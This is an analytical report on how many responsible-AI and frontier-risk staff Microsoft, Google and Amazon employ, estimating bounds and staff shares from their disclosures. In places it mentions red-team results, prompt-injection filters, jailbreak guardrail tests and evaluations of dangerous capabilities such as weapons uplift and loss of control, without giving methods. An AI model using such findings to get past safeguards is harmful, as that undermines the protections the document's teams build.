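Training hours count the time of everyone who receives the training, most of whom presumably do other jobs. Twenty thousand hours could mean 20,000 employees who each took a one-hour course, or 500 who each spent a full week. A full-time employee works around 1,800 hours a year, so 20,000 hours is about what 11 people work in a year, and 90,000 hours is what 50 people work. Amazon doesn't say what period its total covers, and it may be many years.

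Combining the three figures doesn't help, because none of them includes the time responsible-AI staff spent. A company could increase all three without hiring any specialists, by funding more university research, releasing more small tools and making an online course compulsory. It could also hire 100 people to test its models and see little change in any of the three figures.

These Amazon documents don't give a company-wide total, a full-time figure or the size of any single responsible-AI team. A reader who needs a number could still check Amazon's securities filings and testimony to legislators, or ask its press office. Without a sourced figure, a table comparing the three companies should list Amazon's headcount as "unknown" rather than as zero or an estimate based on the number of tools.

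### Reported cuts

Reports of layoffs sometimes reveal the size of a team that a company has never disclosed, as happened when Google reorganised its Responsible Innovation team. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others had reduced their responsible-AI teams in recent months, according to Fortune (2023). Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* put the number of people affected "in the dozens" across the companies. If that means fewer than 100, the five companies it names lost fewer than 20 people each on average. The figure doesn't show how many remained, so readers can't tell what share of its responsible-AI staff Amazon lost.

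The most specific report about Amazon concerns Twitch, its livestreaming service. In Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023), former employees said Twitch had closed a new team that monitored the ethics of its AI work. Twitch had also laid off about 15 percent of the staff who watched for abusive or illegal behaviour, but the article doesn't give the total, so the number of people laid off is unclear. These monitors did trust and safety work, so a responsible-AI count might not have included them. It would have included the AI ethics team, though a researcher who looked only at Amazon's central teams could easily have missed it.

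In July 2026 Amazon cut jobs in its AGI organisation. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026) reports that the company was refocusing its AI efforts while continuing to spend heavily on the technology. A spokesperson told Reuters that Amazon was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Trims AGI Team to Focus on Core Initiatives*. The responsible-AI scientists whom Amazon Science profiled worked in this organisation, so the cuts may have affected their team. Amazon didn't disclose how many jobs it cut or identify all the teams involved.

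## Sorting the people counted by job

When Microsoft published its first total in May 2023, it said the people counted worked in policy, engineering, research, sales and "other core functions", but it didn't give a number for each group. Readers can still work out what each kind of employee does and which kinds a company says it includes. This matters because including or excluding just one or two kinds of job can change a company's total a great deal.

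### What people in each job do

Policy specialists write a company's internal rules for AI. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI leads this work. It chooses topics by watching for new laws, incidents and red-team findings, then consults researchers, engineers and lawyers on each new rule. A policy specialist might spend a week rewriting one requirement because engineers say they can't test for it.

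Lawyers and compliance staff check that products obey the law. In February 2025 the EU banned certain uses of AI, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). Microsoft sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find existing systems that might break the ban, and experts read the answers and followed up on unclear ones.

Fairness researchers study whether a system treats groups of people differently. For example, when Microsoft added speech processing to its Phi-4 model, it compared how well the model transcribed speakers of different genders and ages, and found very small differences. Researchers spend much of their time deciding what to measure, since everyone who labels a model's answers as "demeaning" needs to mean the same thing by the word.

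Trust and safety staff deal with abuse. In 2024 Microsoft opened a site where election candidates could report deepfakes that appeared on its consumer services. Someone has to watch each reported clip and decide whether it is fake and whether it breaks the rules.

Engineers build the safeguards. An engineer might spend a week on a filter that catches malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email that an AI system reads. If the filter is too strict, it also blocks harmless text, so the engineer has to keep adjusting and retesting it.

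Red teamers look for failures before release. Those who tested Phi-4 found that it guessed personal attributes from a speaker's voice in 27 percent of test prompts, most often personality or place of origin. Instructing the model not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4 percent.

Sales and customer staff help other organisations use the technology. A consultant who builds an AI system for a hospital finds out how doctors will use it, explains its limits, and submits the project for internal review if mistakes could harm patients.

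The table shows how these jobs are counted in Microsoft's totals for 2023 and 2024, and in the Google research organisation that was supposed to grow to 200 people. The Google entries rely mainly on the description that Tulsee Doshi, the organisation's head of product, gave Tech Brew in 2022.

| Job | Microsoft's totals | Google's research organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Inside | Outside |
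| Legal and compliance | Compliance inside, lawyers unclear | Legal outside, compliance unclear |
| Fairness research | Inside | Mostly inside, except specialists in fields such as image recognition |
| Trust and safety | Unclear | Unclear, probably outside |
| Engineering | Inside, but unclear which engineers | Some inside, product teams outside |
| Red teaming | Inside | Unclear |
| Sales and customer work | Inside | Unclear, probably outside |

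"Inside" means that Microsoft counts some of the people who do this job, but not necessarily all of them. It doesn't count its whole sales force, for example. Google's figure would have left out the kind of policy staff that Microsoft includes, so the two numbers would not have been comparable even if Google had reached 200. Amazon hasn't given a total in its main documents, so there is no count to sort by job.

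### How Microsoft organises these jobs

Microsoft described its structure in detail in 2025. A vice president in each part of the business is accountable for how that part follows responsible-AI policy, and sits on a company-wide council. Under the vice president, a division lead runs the work, and lead champions keep teams informed and help them with procedures. All of them belong to the governance community. The researchers in the wider responsible AI community come from Microsoft Research and Aether, an internal committee set up in 2017.

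In 2023, for example, a champion helped the team behind Copilot for Security, an AI tool for security analysts, recognise that the product might need a special review. One concern was that analysts could come across offensive content or malicious code in the material they were investigating. According to Microsoft, the team designed the tool to show such content only when an analyst asks for it.

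Champions are also the only job group in the 2024 total whose size Microsoft gave. There were over 140, about a third of the community. If they all had other duties, they would account for most of the part-timers, who numbered about 200 at most, leaving roughly 60 in other roles, such as sales and research. The full-time staff, at least 200 people, would be divided in unknown proportions among the red team, the Office of Responsible AI, shared infrastructure, launch checks and research. Some champions may work on responsible AI full time, in which case there were more part-timers in other roles.

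Using the 2025 structure to divide the 2024 total would be risky, because the two may not describe the same group. In 2023 Microsoft said that responsible AI was at least a core part of the job for everyone it counted. A vice president who runs a large product division may not meet that test, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it counted such people. In 2026 Microsoft also described employees who build custom systems for customers as members of the responsible AI community. They may be some of the "sales" staff of 2023, or Microsoft may have widened the community since then. If it publishes a new total, part of any change could come from a change in definition.

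### What Microsoft's reviewers work on

Much of the community's work is reviewing products before release. For an ordinary generative AI product, an employee answers a few factual questions about it, and an internal system uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. Experts then advise the product team on how to meet them.

Some projects also need a sensitive-use review. Microsoft requires one if the foreseeable use or misuse of a system meets any of these criteria:

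- It could have a major effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life. An example is a system that decides who gets healthcare first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might.
- It could restrict people's human rights. Cameras with image recognition in public places, for instance, could limit the right to assemble.

All of these criteria concern what a system could do to people, regardless of how capable it is. A simple model that ranks patients meets the first, while a far more capable model that suggests spreadsheet formulas may meet none.

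Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report from the radiologist's findings, was one of the features that needed this review. The main danger was that the draft would mention something the radiologist hadn't found, or leave out where in the body a finding was. Practising radiologists helped the product team measure these errors. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team made sure no draft could enter a patient's record without a radiologist's approval. Microsoft then tried the feature on 40,000 reports with over 100 radiologists. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged.

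It is also hard to decide whom to count in this case. A responsible-AI total should include the reviewers but not the outside radiologists, although their work was essential. The product manager who organised the testing and changed the design in response is harder to classify, and may have spent more hours on safety that month than any of the reviewers.

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out over 450 sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. In 2023 it received 300 sensitive-use submissions. More than 30 percent of the recent sensitive-use cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some independence. Nearly 30 percent were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of these custom systems (roughly 28) were in healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth (roughly 13) were in financial services. Customer staff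 submitted the custom-system cases, which supports Microsoft's decision to include them in the community.

Microsoft doesn't say how long a review takes, so the staff needed can only be estimated roughly. If a sensitive-use review takes ten days of expert time and an ordinary one takes two, the year's reviews would take about 9,500 working days, a year's work for a little over 40 full-time people. If both kinds took twice as long, Microsoft would need about 85 people, still less than half of the full-time responsible-AI staff it reported in 2024. Most of the community therefore probably does other work, such as building tools, testing models, doing research and preparing cases inside product teams.

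### Adding trust and safety or security staff

AI ethics work often happens outside teams with "responsible AI" in their name. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, and found such work under the headings of responsible AI, AI ethics, and trust and safety. Some of the people interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) worked in trust and safety or in civic integrity teams, which deal with threats to elections and public debate.

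Ahlawat and colleagues point out that many trust and safety employees have nothing to do with AI ethics, and for their study they recruited only those whose jobs centred on it. A company could use the same rule for its headcount. Suppose it has 400 people in its responsible AI community and 1,000 in trust and safety, 100 of whom work mainly on the abuse of AI products. It could report 400 people by leaving out trust and safety, 500 by applying the rule, or 1,400 by counting everyone. The middle figure is the most informative, but the company could defend any of them with a broad or narrow definition of responsible AI.

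Counting security staff could change a total even more. If Microsoft's 2024 community had included the 3,000 or more engineers who attended its workshops on AI agents, the headcount would have grown more than eightfold, from about 400 to about 3,400. If each spent one day a month on AI risks, together they would add only about 150 full-time equivalents, increasing the effort by perhaps half.

Still, some security work clearly belongs under responsible AI. Microsoft described a criminal group that collected customers' login details from public websites, used them to access AI services, and sold that access to others along with instructions for producing harmful content. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit investigated, and the company cut off the group's access and seized one of its websites under a court order. Microsoft doesn't name this unit when it describes its responsible AI community, though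 it may not have meant to list every team. Ideally, a company would report trust and safety staff and security staff on separate lines, with an estimate of the time they spend on AI.

An employee headcount can also leave people out. Five of the 26 people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study worked on AI ethics as contractors or volunteers, and some of them were doing essential jobs that their company hadn't given enough resources. A company that counts only its own employees would normally omit the contractors, and it might also miss the volunteers if responsible AI isn't part of their official duties.

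### Product research and science projects

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in May 2024 that Microsoft was counting work that had little to do with safety. For example, it wrote that the responsible AI team had been accelerating scientific discovery, and that a large portion of the team did basic quality control on Microsoft's products.

The first example is a mistake, because Microsoft set scientific discovery as a goal for its programme for outside academics. That programme had reached 212 lead researchers at 117 institutions. Its goals also include research on aligning AI with human values, which the critics didn't mention. The total may include a few Microsoft employees who run the programme, but that wouldn't make chemistry or biology a significant part of the community's work.

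Some Microsoft scientists use AI to discover new materials, and their projects increasingly go through sensitive-use review. The reviewers study how someone could misuse the results and decide what safeguards the project needs. That review is responsible-AI work, but the scientists mostly aren't doing such work themselves, and Microsoft doesn't say that it counts them.

To support its claim about quality control, the Center for AI Policy cited an Excel add-in that helps people check AI-written code, a case study of how business users respond to explanations of AI output, and research on when programmers find code suggestions useful. Microsoft attributed this research to people affiliated with Microsoft Research and Aether. It didn't say that they were among the 400. Some of them may have been, since the total includes researchers and Microsoft later listed both groups as part of the community.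 But these few projects can't show that "a large portion" of the staff do this kind of work. The same pages of Microsoft's report also describe research on privacy leaks, security flaws in AI coding tools, and text that stereotypes people by gender or sexuality.

Whether the Excel add-in counts as safety research depends partly on who uses it. Microsoft presented it as a way to reduce overreliance, where people accept an AI system's answer without checking it. A tool that reveals errors is mostly a convenience if the code calculates a marketing budget, but it could prevent an injury if the code calculates drug doses.

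The critics could have found a better example in Microsoft's account of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. The team listed among the product's risks that it might not make programmers more productive. Microsoft then reported a survey of 450 developers at Accenture, in which 90 percent said they wrote better code with the tool. This would ordinarily be called market research, but the team included it in its responsible-AI process. The Center for AI Policy was right that Microsoft defines responsibility broadly, but it had no evidence of how many of the 400 people spent their time on such work.

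The group also searched Microsoft's report for words such as "catastrophe", "weapon" and "nuclear" and found none. This suggests extreme risks weren't prominent in the report, but it is weak evidence about staffing. Microsoft wrote about some of the same dangers in other words, including plans for outside experts to test highly capable models for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks.

### Why fairness, privacy and abuse work matters

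Even someone who worries mainly about extreme risks has reason to count the other staff, because they prevent harm too, often to people who never chose to use AI. In 2023, for example, reviewers found that chatbots could make unfounded claims about real people. A company's chatbot for questions about staff benefits might also answer a manager's question about an employee's performance, even though it has no information on the subject. The employee could lose a promotion because of an invented answer and never learn why. Reviewers can prevent this by having the product team restrict which questions the chatbot answers.

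A company can sometimes measure the results of abuse prevention. Microsoft asked NewsGuard, which rates news sources, to test its image generator, Designer, by requesting pictures that supported false stories about politics and elections. Of the 275 images, 12 percent were problematic. After improving its safeguards and repeating the prompts that had caused trouble, Microsoft reported a figure of 3.6 percent. These percentages fit a fall from 33 problematic images to 10. Stopping about two thirds of the known failures is useful, but the safeguards may do less well against new prompts, because Microsoft was retesting ones it had already seen fail.

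It is better to sort the staff into groups than to leave some of them out of the count. A reader who wants to know whether Microsoft protects people from discrimination or fraud needs a different part of the total from one who wants to know about biological weapons.

### How much authority the staff have

Two people with the same job title can have very different power over a product. Most of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had no product of their own and had to persuade product teams to work with them. They spent much of their time building relationships, giving workshops and finding colleagues willing to try their ideas. One said of an earlier team, "We had no actual responsibility for any product."

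The arguments that tended to work in these negotiations were that regulators might demand a change and that the change would improve the product's quality. Blake Lemoine likewise told Tech Brew that other teams at Google wouldn't work with the ethics researchers unless the researchers could "sell the idea that ethics makes the products better". As a result, a harm that is legal and doesn't bother customers may get little attention, however many ethics staff a company employs. Ahlawat and colleagues call this "minimum viable ethics".

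Their interviews took place between February and July 2023, and practice has become more formal in recent years. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, enthusiasts often did responsible-AI work on their own initiative, and some developers discovered bias only by chance. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised engineers, designers, ethics experts and policy analysts, as well as regular procedures for testing fairness. Some employees' performance targets now include the quality of their documentation.

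Deng and colleagues also found that many employees still lack training and support from their organisations. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have some interest in making the industry look good, but they report these problems at length. A greater weakness is that most of the studies rely on interviews, in which people may describe how a process is supposed to work rather than how it does.

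Microsoft's sensitive-use reviewers appear to have more authority than most of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, because they can set requirements for a product that go beyond the company's general rules. A champion who advises colleagues may have to rely on persuasion. Microsoft's summary of its caseload omits the number of products the reviewers delayed or stopped, which would be a better measure of their power than the number of reviews.

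## Estimating how many work on frontier model risk

Microsoft, Google and Amazon don't appear to publish the number of employees who work on frontier model risk, so readers have to estimate it from indirect evidence. Reported team sizes are the best evidence, because someone has counted the people. A description of a safety test shows that somebody does the work, but it rarely says how many people are involved. Author lists and studies of published research are weaker still, since much of this work never appears in a paper.

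A sensible rule for whom to include in the estimate is also needed, and one option is to count employees whose main job is to test models for dangerous capabilities, build safeguards against those capabilities, or study how people can keep control of very capable systems. This excludes most security staff and an engineer who runs one biology test alongside other work, although both help reduce the risk.

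### Google's responsibility team

In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team, roughly 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The Journal's reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the change (Shopifreaks, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, 2026). The move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September (DIGITIMES, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026).

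The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is clearly frontier work. It also studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Most of that isn't frontier work, because a chatbot doesn't have to be especially capable to harm users, for example by making them emotionally dependent on it. The figure of 90 covers both kinds of work, and the coverage doesn't include a breakdown, so 90 is not a count of Google's frontier-risk staff. Readers could easily mistake it for one, because some headlines call the group Google's "AI safety team".

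Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, but Google turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears that the team would be less able to detect threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

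An earlier Google decision supported the staff's objection. In April 2024 Google moved Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind because, according to its *Building for our AI future*, it wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Two years later it moved a responsibility team the other way. A tester who hears late about a new Gemini capability has less time to test it, even if the team is as large as before.

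As with the Responsible Innovation team, the move changed people's department but not necessarily their jobs. Google DeepMind also manages policy and safety staff together. Tom Lue, its vice president for frontier AI global affairs, oversees legal and public policy teams as well as those for frontier AI safety and governance, according to Stanford's profile *Tom Lue*. Counting only technical departments would therefore miss some people who work on severe risks.

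### Google DeepMind's technical safety researchers

The closest thing to a frontier-risk headcount from any of the three companies is for a different group, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team. In August 2024 Rohin Shah, one of its leaders, wrote on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, that the team could reasonably be counted as anywhere from 30 to 50 people, depending on who was included. Its members study how to supervise systems that may outperform people and how models work internally, and they test for dangerous capabilities under Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

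This is better evidence than the figure of 90, because it comes from a manager who knew the staff and nearly all of the team's work concerns severe risks. Shah also pointed out that the range left out other Google DeepMind safety staff, such as those working on current products. Some of them probably belong in a frontier-risk count too, because training Gemini to refuse to help with a nerve agent, for example, both protects today's users and guards against a severe risk.

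The figure is more than two years old, and the team was growing quickly when Shah gave it. According to the post Shah was commenting on, the team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first months of 2024. A team of 40 that kept growing by 37 percent a year would have had about 75 members by August 2026. But the team might have stopped hiring or lost people to rival laboratories, so 75 only illustrates how far out of date the range could be.

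Adding the 30 to 50 researchers to the 90 people in the responsibility team could count some employees twice. The figures are two years apart, and both groups have tested models for dangerous capabilities, so some people may have moved from one to the other in between. The sum would also include everyone who studies the psychology of chatbot users.

### Microsoft's framework and programmes

All three companies have a frontier safety framework and are among the twelve developers listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The list also includes Magic, a small startup that builds coding models, so a company can evidently publish a framework without a large staff.

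A framework's procedures give some idea of the work involved. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft first runs benchmarks for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering, that tend to come before the dangerous ones. It doesn't test every model for all five. It runs the benchmarks during and after the main phase of training, after later fine-tuning, before deployment, and at least every six months from then on.

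This first stage may take very little labour. Benchmarks are largely automatic, and a team that builds a model would want to measure its coding ability anyway. If Microsoft had five qualifying models and checked each six times a year, and each check took one person a week, the work would take 30 weeks, less than one full-time job. Somebody also has to keep replacing the benchmarks, because Microsoft uses only those on which the best models typically score below 70 percent, and models improve quickly.

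If a model does well enough, Microsoft tests it directly for the dangerous capabilities, which takes far more work. Testers have to find out what the model can do at its best, so they may fine-tune it for the task, connect it to tools, or have several copies work together. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A team could spend months on a single capability, so the number of staff Microsoft needs depends heavily on how many of its models reach this second stage.

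Microsoft wrote that the early-2026 additions on loss of control and harmful manipulation did not reflect shifts in operational policy, so they may not be a sign of new hiring.

Some of Microsoft's other programmes sound more relevant to severe risks than they are. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI launched an Emerging Technologies programme to examine "frontier AI capabilities". Microsoft's examples are memory and agents that operate a computer, so "frontier" here seems to mean new rather than severely dangerous. An assistant that remembers a user's illness raises a privacy problem, but it doesn't threaten public safety on a large scale. Microsoft also has an early-access scheme called the Frontier program, which let customers try an office agent, Copilot Cowork, in March 2026. A search of staff profiles for "frontier" would find people from both programmes.

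The development chapter of Microsoft's 2026 report includes full case studies of two image generators, Copilot Cowork, and a health assistant. The main concerns were violent or sexual images, hidden instructions that could hijack the agent, and health answers without a credible source. None of these is among the framework's five capabilities. This suggests that much of the testing effort goes into other risks, although Microsoft may have picked the products that most interest its customers.

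A shorter passage covers MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model that Microsoft released for public preview in August 2026. The developers assessed the risk of cyber misuse, which falls under the framework, along with harmful content and the risks of agents. But their training method makes it hard to say who worked on safety. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* explains that safety was part of the same training process as capability, and that helping with an unsafe request and refusing a harmless one both counted as defects. The engineers who designed that process were making the model safer and more useful at the same time, so Microsoft could defend counting all of them as safety staff, or none.

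### Amazon's framework and Nova Premier

Amazon set out three thresholds in its Frontier Model Safety Framework. A model crosses one of them if it could do any of the following:

- guide someone who isn't an expert through producing and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- help a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable new security flaws and automate their exploitation
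- replace human researchers entirely in developing frontier models that pose severe risks

Amazon tests its models with automated benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model. It then checks separately whether the safeguards work. The team that runs the threshold evaluations must report any model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice president responsible for developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. So Amazon planned for at least one team to do this work and report its findings to people who can stop a launch, but the framework doesn't give the team's size. Amazon also mentions in-house and external red teamers with expertise in these risks, as well as trust and safety and threat intelligence staff who watch for attackers. Most of them presumably have other duties.

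The test results Amazon reports for Nova Premier, a model it released in 2025, are not evidence of how many people it has working on frontier risk. Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety* describes two tests by outside firms. PRISM Eval counted how many increasingly sophisticated attempts it took to make a model produce harmful content. The average was 43 for Nova Premier, 37.7 for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and 6.5 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. ActiveFence tried prompts from all eight parts of Amazon's definition of responsible AI and flagged 12 percent for Nova Premier, against 20.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

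Both firms mainly tested guardrails, the protections that stop a model from giving a harmful answer. A model that described how to make a poison at the first request, but got the chemistry too wrong to be useful, would do badly on a guardrail test and still be far below Amazon's weapons threshold. PRISM Eval's topics included weapons, along with defamation and hate speech, so its work overlaps with frontier risk. But the testers worked for PRISM Eval and ActiveFence, so they wouldn't appear in an Amazon headcount.

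Amazon described the threshold evaluations in a separate paper, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025). Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues tested the model in all three areas and concluded that it was safe to release. The paper is much better evidence that Amazon carries out its framework, and it includes a list of names.

### Counting authors

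The threshold paper has seven authors, and Amazon's post about the outside tests acknowledges two people. These lists are more useful than a phrase such as "a team of dedicated responsible AI experts" because they show that particular people took part.

Counting a paper's authors can overstate the size of a team, because researchers often spend a few weeks on a paper and then return to other work, and a manager may be listed after mainly reading drafts. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), in which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested early Gemini models for abilities such as hacking and deception, has more than 20 authors, but some may not have worked on such tests full time. The Gemini technical reports are no use for this estimate because they cover the whole model and list well over a thousand contributors.

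A paper's list of names can also undercount a team. It may omit the engineers who maintain the testing software and the lawyers who decide what the company can safely publish about weapons. Some employees may prefer not to have their names on a paper about biological attacks. A company can also keep the results of its most sensitive tests secret, leaving no paper to count names from.

Seven is therefore a reasonable minimum for the number of people who contributed to Amazon's evaluation, but the equivalent number of full-time staff could be lower. If each of the seven spent a quarter of a year on the tests, their combined work would equal that of less than two full-time employees over a year.

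### Studies of published research

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2024) analysed more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations to measure companies' research output. It found that most AI firms published little or nothing on responsible AI, and that the leading firms published far less on it than on conventional AI. Companies' responsible-AI research covered a narrower range of topics than academic work, and industry patents rarely built on the responsible-AI literature.

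This supports the view that responsible AI is a small part of what these companies do, at least in public. It is much weaker evidence about frontier risk, because Ahmed and colleagues defined responsible AI as the study of AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. A paper on whether a model would resist being shut down might not have counted. Relying on peer-reviewed articles is another weakness, since safety researchers at AI companies often publish preprints or blog posts.

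Strauss and colleagues came closer to the question in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI they collected from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178, or about 12 percent, were about safety and reliability. The papers came from six universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), but not Amazon. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and on testing before release, while attention to problems such as bias declined.

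That is some evidence against the assumption that hardly anyone at these companies works on frontier risk, because the growing categories include dangerous-capability tests and research on control. But they also include much ordinary product work, such as getting a model to follow instructions or checking its answers for mistakes. The 12 percent is also a share of papers rather than researchers, and a fairness specialist may publish five papers in a year while a colleague who tests for biological risks publishes none.

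### Bounds for each company

Google's minimum is about 30 people. This assumes that the AGI Safety & Alignment team is at least as large as the lower end of Shah's 2024 range, and that nearly all its members work mainly on severe risks. Both seem safe enough. The true number is probably higher, because the minimum excludes the weapons testers in the responsibility team. We can't estimate a maximum. The two groups would have up to 140 members combined at their reported sizes, but the AGI Safety & Alignment team may have grown since 2024, and Google also has safety staff in other groups.

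Microsoft's figures give a maximum for the number of people who worked full time on frontier risk in the spring of 2024, but hardly any minimum. All of them should have been among the full-time members of the responsible AI community, who probably numbered a little over 200. This assumes that Microsoft counted everyone who did such work and that "more than half" meant only slightly more than half. If it meant three quarters, the maximum would be about 300. The real number must have been lower, because the full-time members also included people who worked on policy and launch checks.

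At the low end, Microsoft's framework requires people to run the tests, and internal experts who are independent of the developers to decide when to bring in outsiders. A handful of employees could do this, and they might have other duties. The maximum is also out of date, because Microsoft has since built its own general-purpose reasoning model and may have hired safety researchers for it.

Amazon's minimum is seven contributors, assuming that all the authors of the threshold paper were employees. There is no basis for a maximum.

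| Company | Minimum | Maximum | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 30 | Unknown | The research team hasn't shrunk since August 2024 |
| Microsoft | A handful | A little over 200, in spring 2024 | "More than half" full time meant only slightly more than half |
| Amazon | 7, perhaps part time | Unknown | All the paper's authors were employees |

These numbers are not a ranking of the companies. Google has the highest minimum partly because one of its managers answered a question about team size. Still, Google probably has more people working on frontier risk than Amazon, since it has a research team of at least 30 and a separate group that tests for weapons risks.

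At most about half of Microsoft's responsible-AI staff worked full time on frontier risk in 2024, and the share was almost certainly well under half. It may have been less than a tenth, or about 40 people. The company's case studies and the light first stage of its testing both suggest a share that low, but neither rules out a team of 60.

### Outside evaluators and partner laboratories

A company could reply that its own staff do only part of the work, and Microsoft has the strongest case for saying so. Besides the eight firms and government institutes that advise it on high-severity risks, it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. Its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute let evaluators with national security expertise test its models. It is also building a network of outside red teamers that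 includes 18 universities. Google may also bring in external evaluators when it needs more evidence of how close a model is to one of its thresholds.

Relying on outsiders makes sense for some of this work. Few AI companies need a full-time specialist in radiological weapons, and a government institute may have classified knowledge that a company can't get by hiring. An evaluator who doesn't depend on the company for a salary may also find it easier to report bad news.

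Counting partners exaggerates how much labour they add. If each of Microsoft's eight specialist partners assigned three people for a month, 24 more people would be working on severe risks, but they would contribute only two years of full-time work in total. Sometimes an outside party only reviews tests that Microsoft has run itself. Employees also have to choose the evaluators, give them access, and decide what to do about the results. At Amazon, senior leaders make the final decision on whether to release a model, using reports from an internal team.

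Partner laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic also test the models that Microsoft and Amazon resell. Amazon's framework applies only to models that Amazon develops. Microsoft also checks other companies' models if it modifies them using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Below that level, it can rely largely on the developer's frontier-risk tests, so it needs fewer testers than a company that trains all the models it sells.

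That is a good reason not to criticise a cloud provider merely for having a small frontier-risk team, but it doesn't justify adding the partner's staff to the provider's total. All three companies sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, so counting partner staff would put the same Anthropic tester in three headcounts.

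## Converting the totals into comparable shares

Comparing companies of different sizes requires weighting each headcount by working time, then dividing the result by a larger group, such as all AI staff. Of the three companies, only Microsoft has published enough for a rough attempt.

The first step uses this formula:

full-time equivalents = F + p(N − F)

N is the total number of people, F is the number who work on responsible AI full time, and p is the average share of working time the rest spend on it.

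For Microsoft in spring 2024, reasonable illustrative values are N = 408 and F = 205, which leaves 203 part-timers. If they spend an average of a tenth of their time on responsible AI, or half a day a week, they do the work of about 20 full-time people, and the full-time equivalent total is about 225. If they spend half their time on it, the total is about 307.

Microsoft published "over 400", "more than half" and a growth rate. The figures 408 and 205 are estimates based on those statements, and the value of p is an assumption. Microsoft's 2023 description of responsible AI as a core part of the part-timers' jobs suggests that 0.1 is low, since few people would describe half a day a week that way, but it fits 0.3 and 0.7 equally well.

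A wrong value for F can matter as much as a wrong value for p. If "more than half" meant three quarters, 306 people worked full time, and the result would be 316 at p = 0.1 and 357 at p = 0.5. But if the total of 408 and the full-time count of 205 are right, the result must lie between them, however much time the part-timers spend on this work.

### Choosing a denominator

In May 2024 the Center for AI Policy divided its assumed 300 full-time equivalents by 7,133, the number of AI employees that the analytics company glass.ai had counted at Microsoft in March 2023. It concluded that "at most" 4 percent of Microsoft's AI workforce was working on responsibility. The division gives 4.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with 225 full-time equivalents.

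Microsoft had about 221,000 full-time employees at the end of June 2023, of whom 72,000 worked in product research and development, according to its annual report (Microsoft, 2023). Both figures can serve as larger denominators.

| Denominator | Share with 225 full-time equivalents | Share with 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,133 AI staff, March 2023 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 72,000 product research and development staff, June 2023 | 0.31% | 0.42% |
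| 221,000 employees, June 2023 | 0.10% | 0.14% |

The choice of denominator affects the share far more than the part-timers' hours do. Going from 225 to 300 raises the share by a third, while going from AI staff to all employees divides it by about 31. Someone could therefore make Microsoft's effort look small or large just by choosing the denominator.

One advantage of using the total workforce as the denominator is that it certainly includes everyone in the responsible AI community, while the 7,133 AI staff may not. The community includes salespeople and policy specialists, whom glass.ai might not have classified as AI employees. If these people account for 100 of the 300 full-time equivalents and were all left out of the AI staff count, only 200 of the 7,133, or 2.8 percent, would be working on responsible AI.

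Microsoft's total workforce includes 89,000 people in operations, which covers manufacturing, distribution, product support and consulting. A low responsible-AI share of that total is therefore weak evidence of how seriously the company takes AI safety. It would be even weaker evidence for Amazon, which employs well over a million people, many of them in warehouses. Dividing by Microsoft's 72,000 research and development employees is a compromise, but that group includes people who work on Xbox and Windows.

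The number of AI staff is therefore the better denominator for judging a company's priorities, as long as it is counted the same way at each company and at about the same time as the responsible-AI staff. The 4 percent estimate meets neither condition.

### Matching the dates

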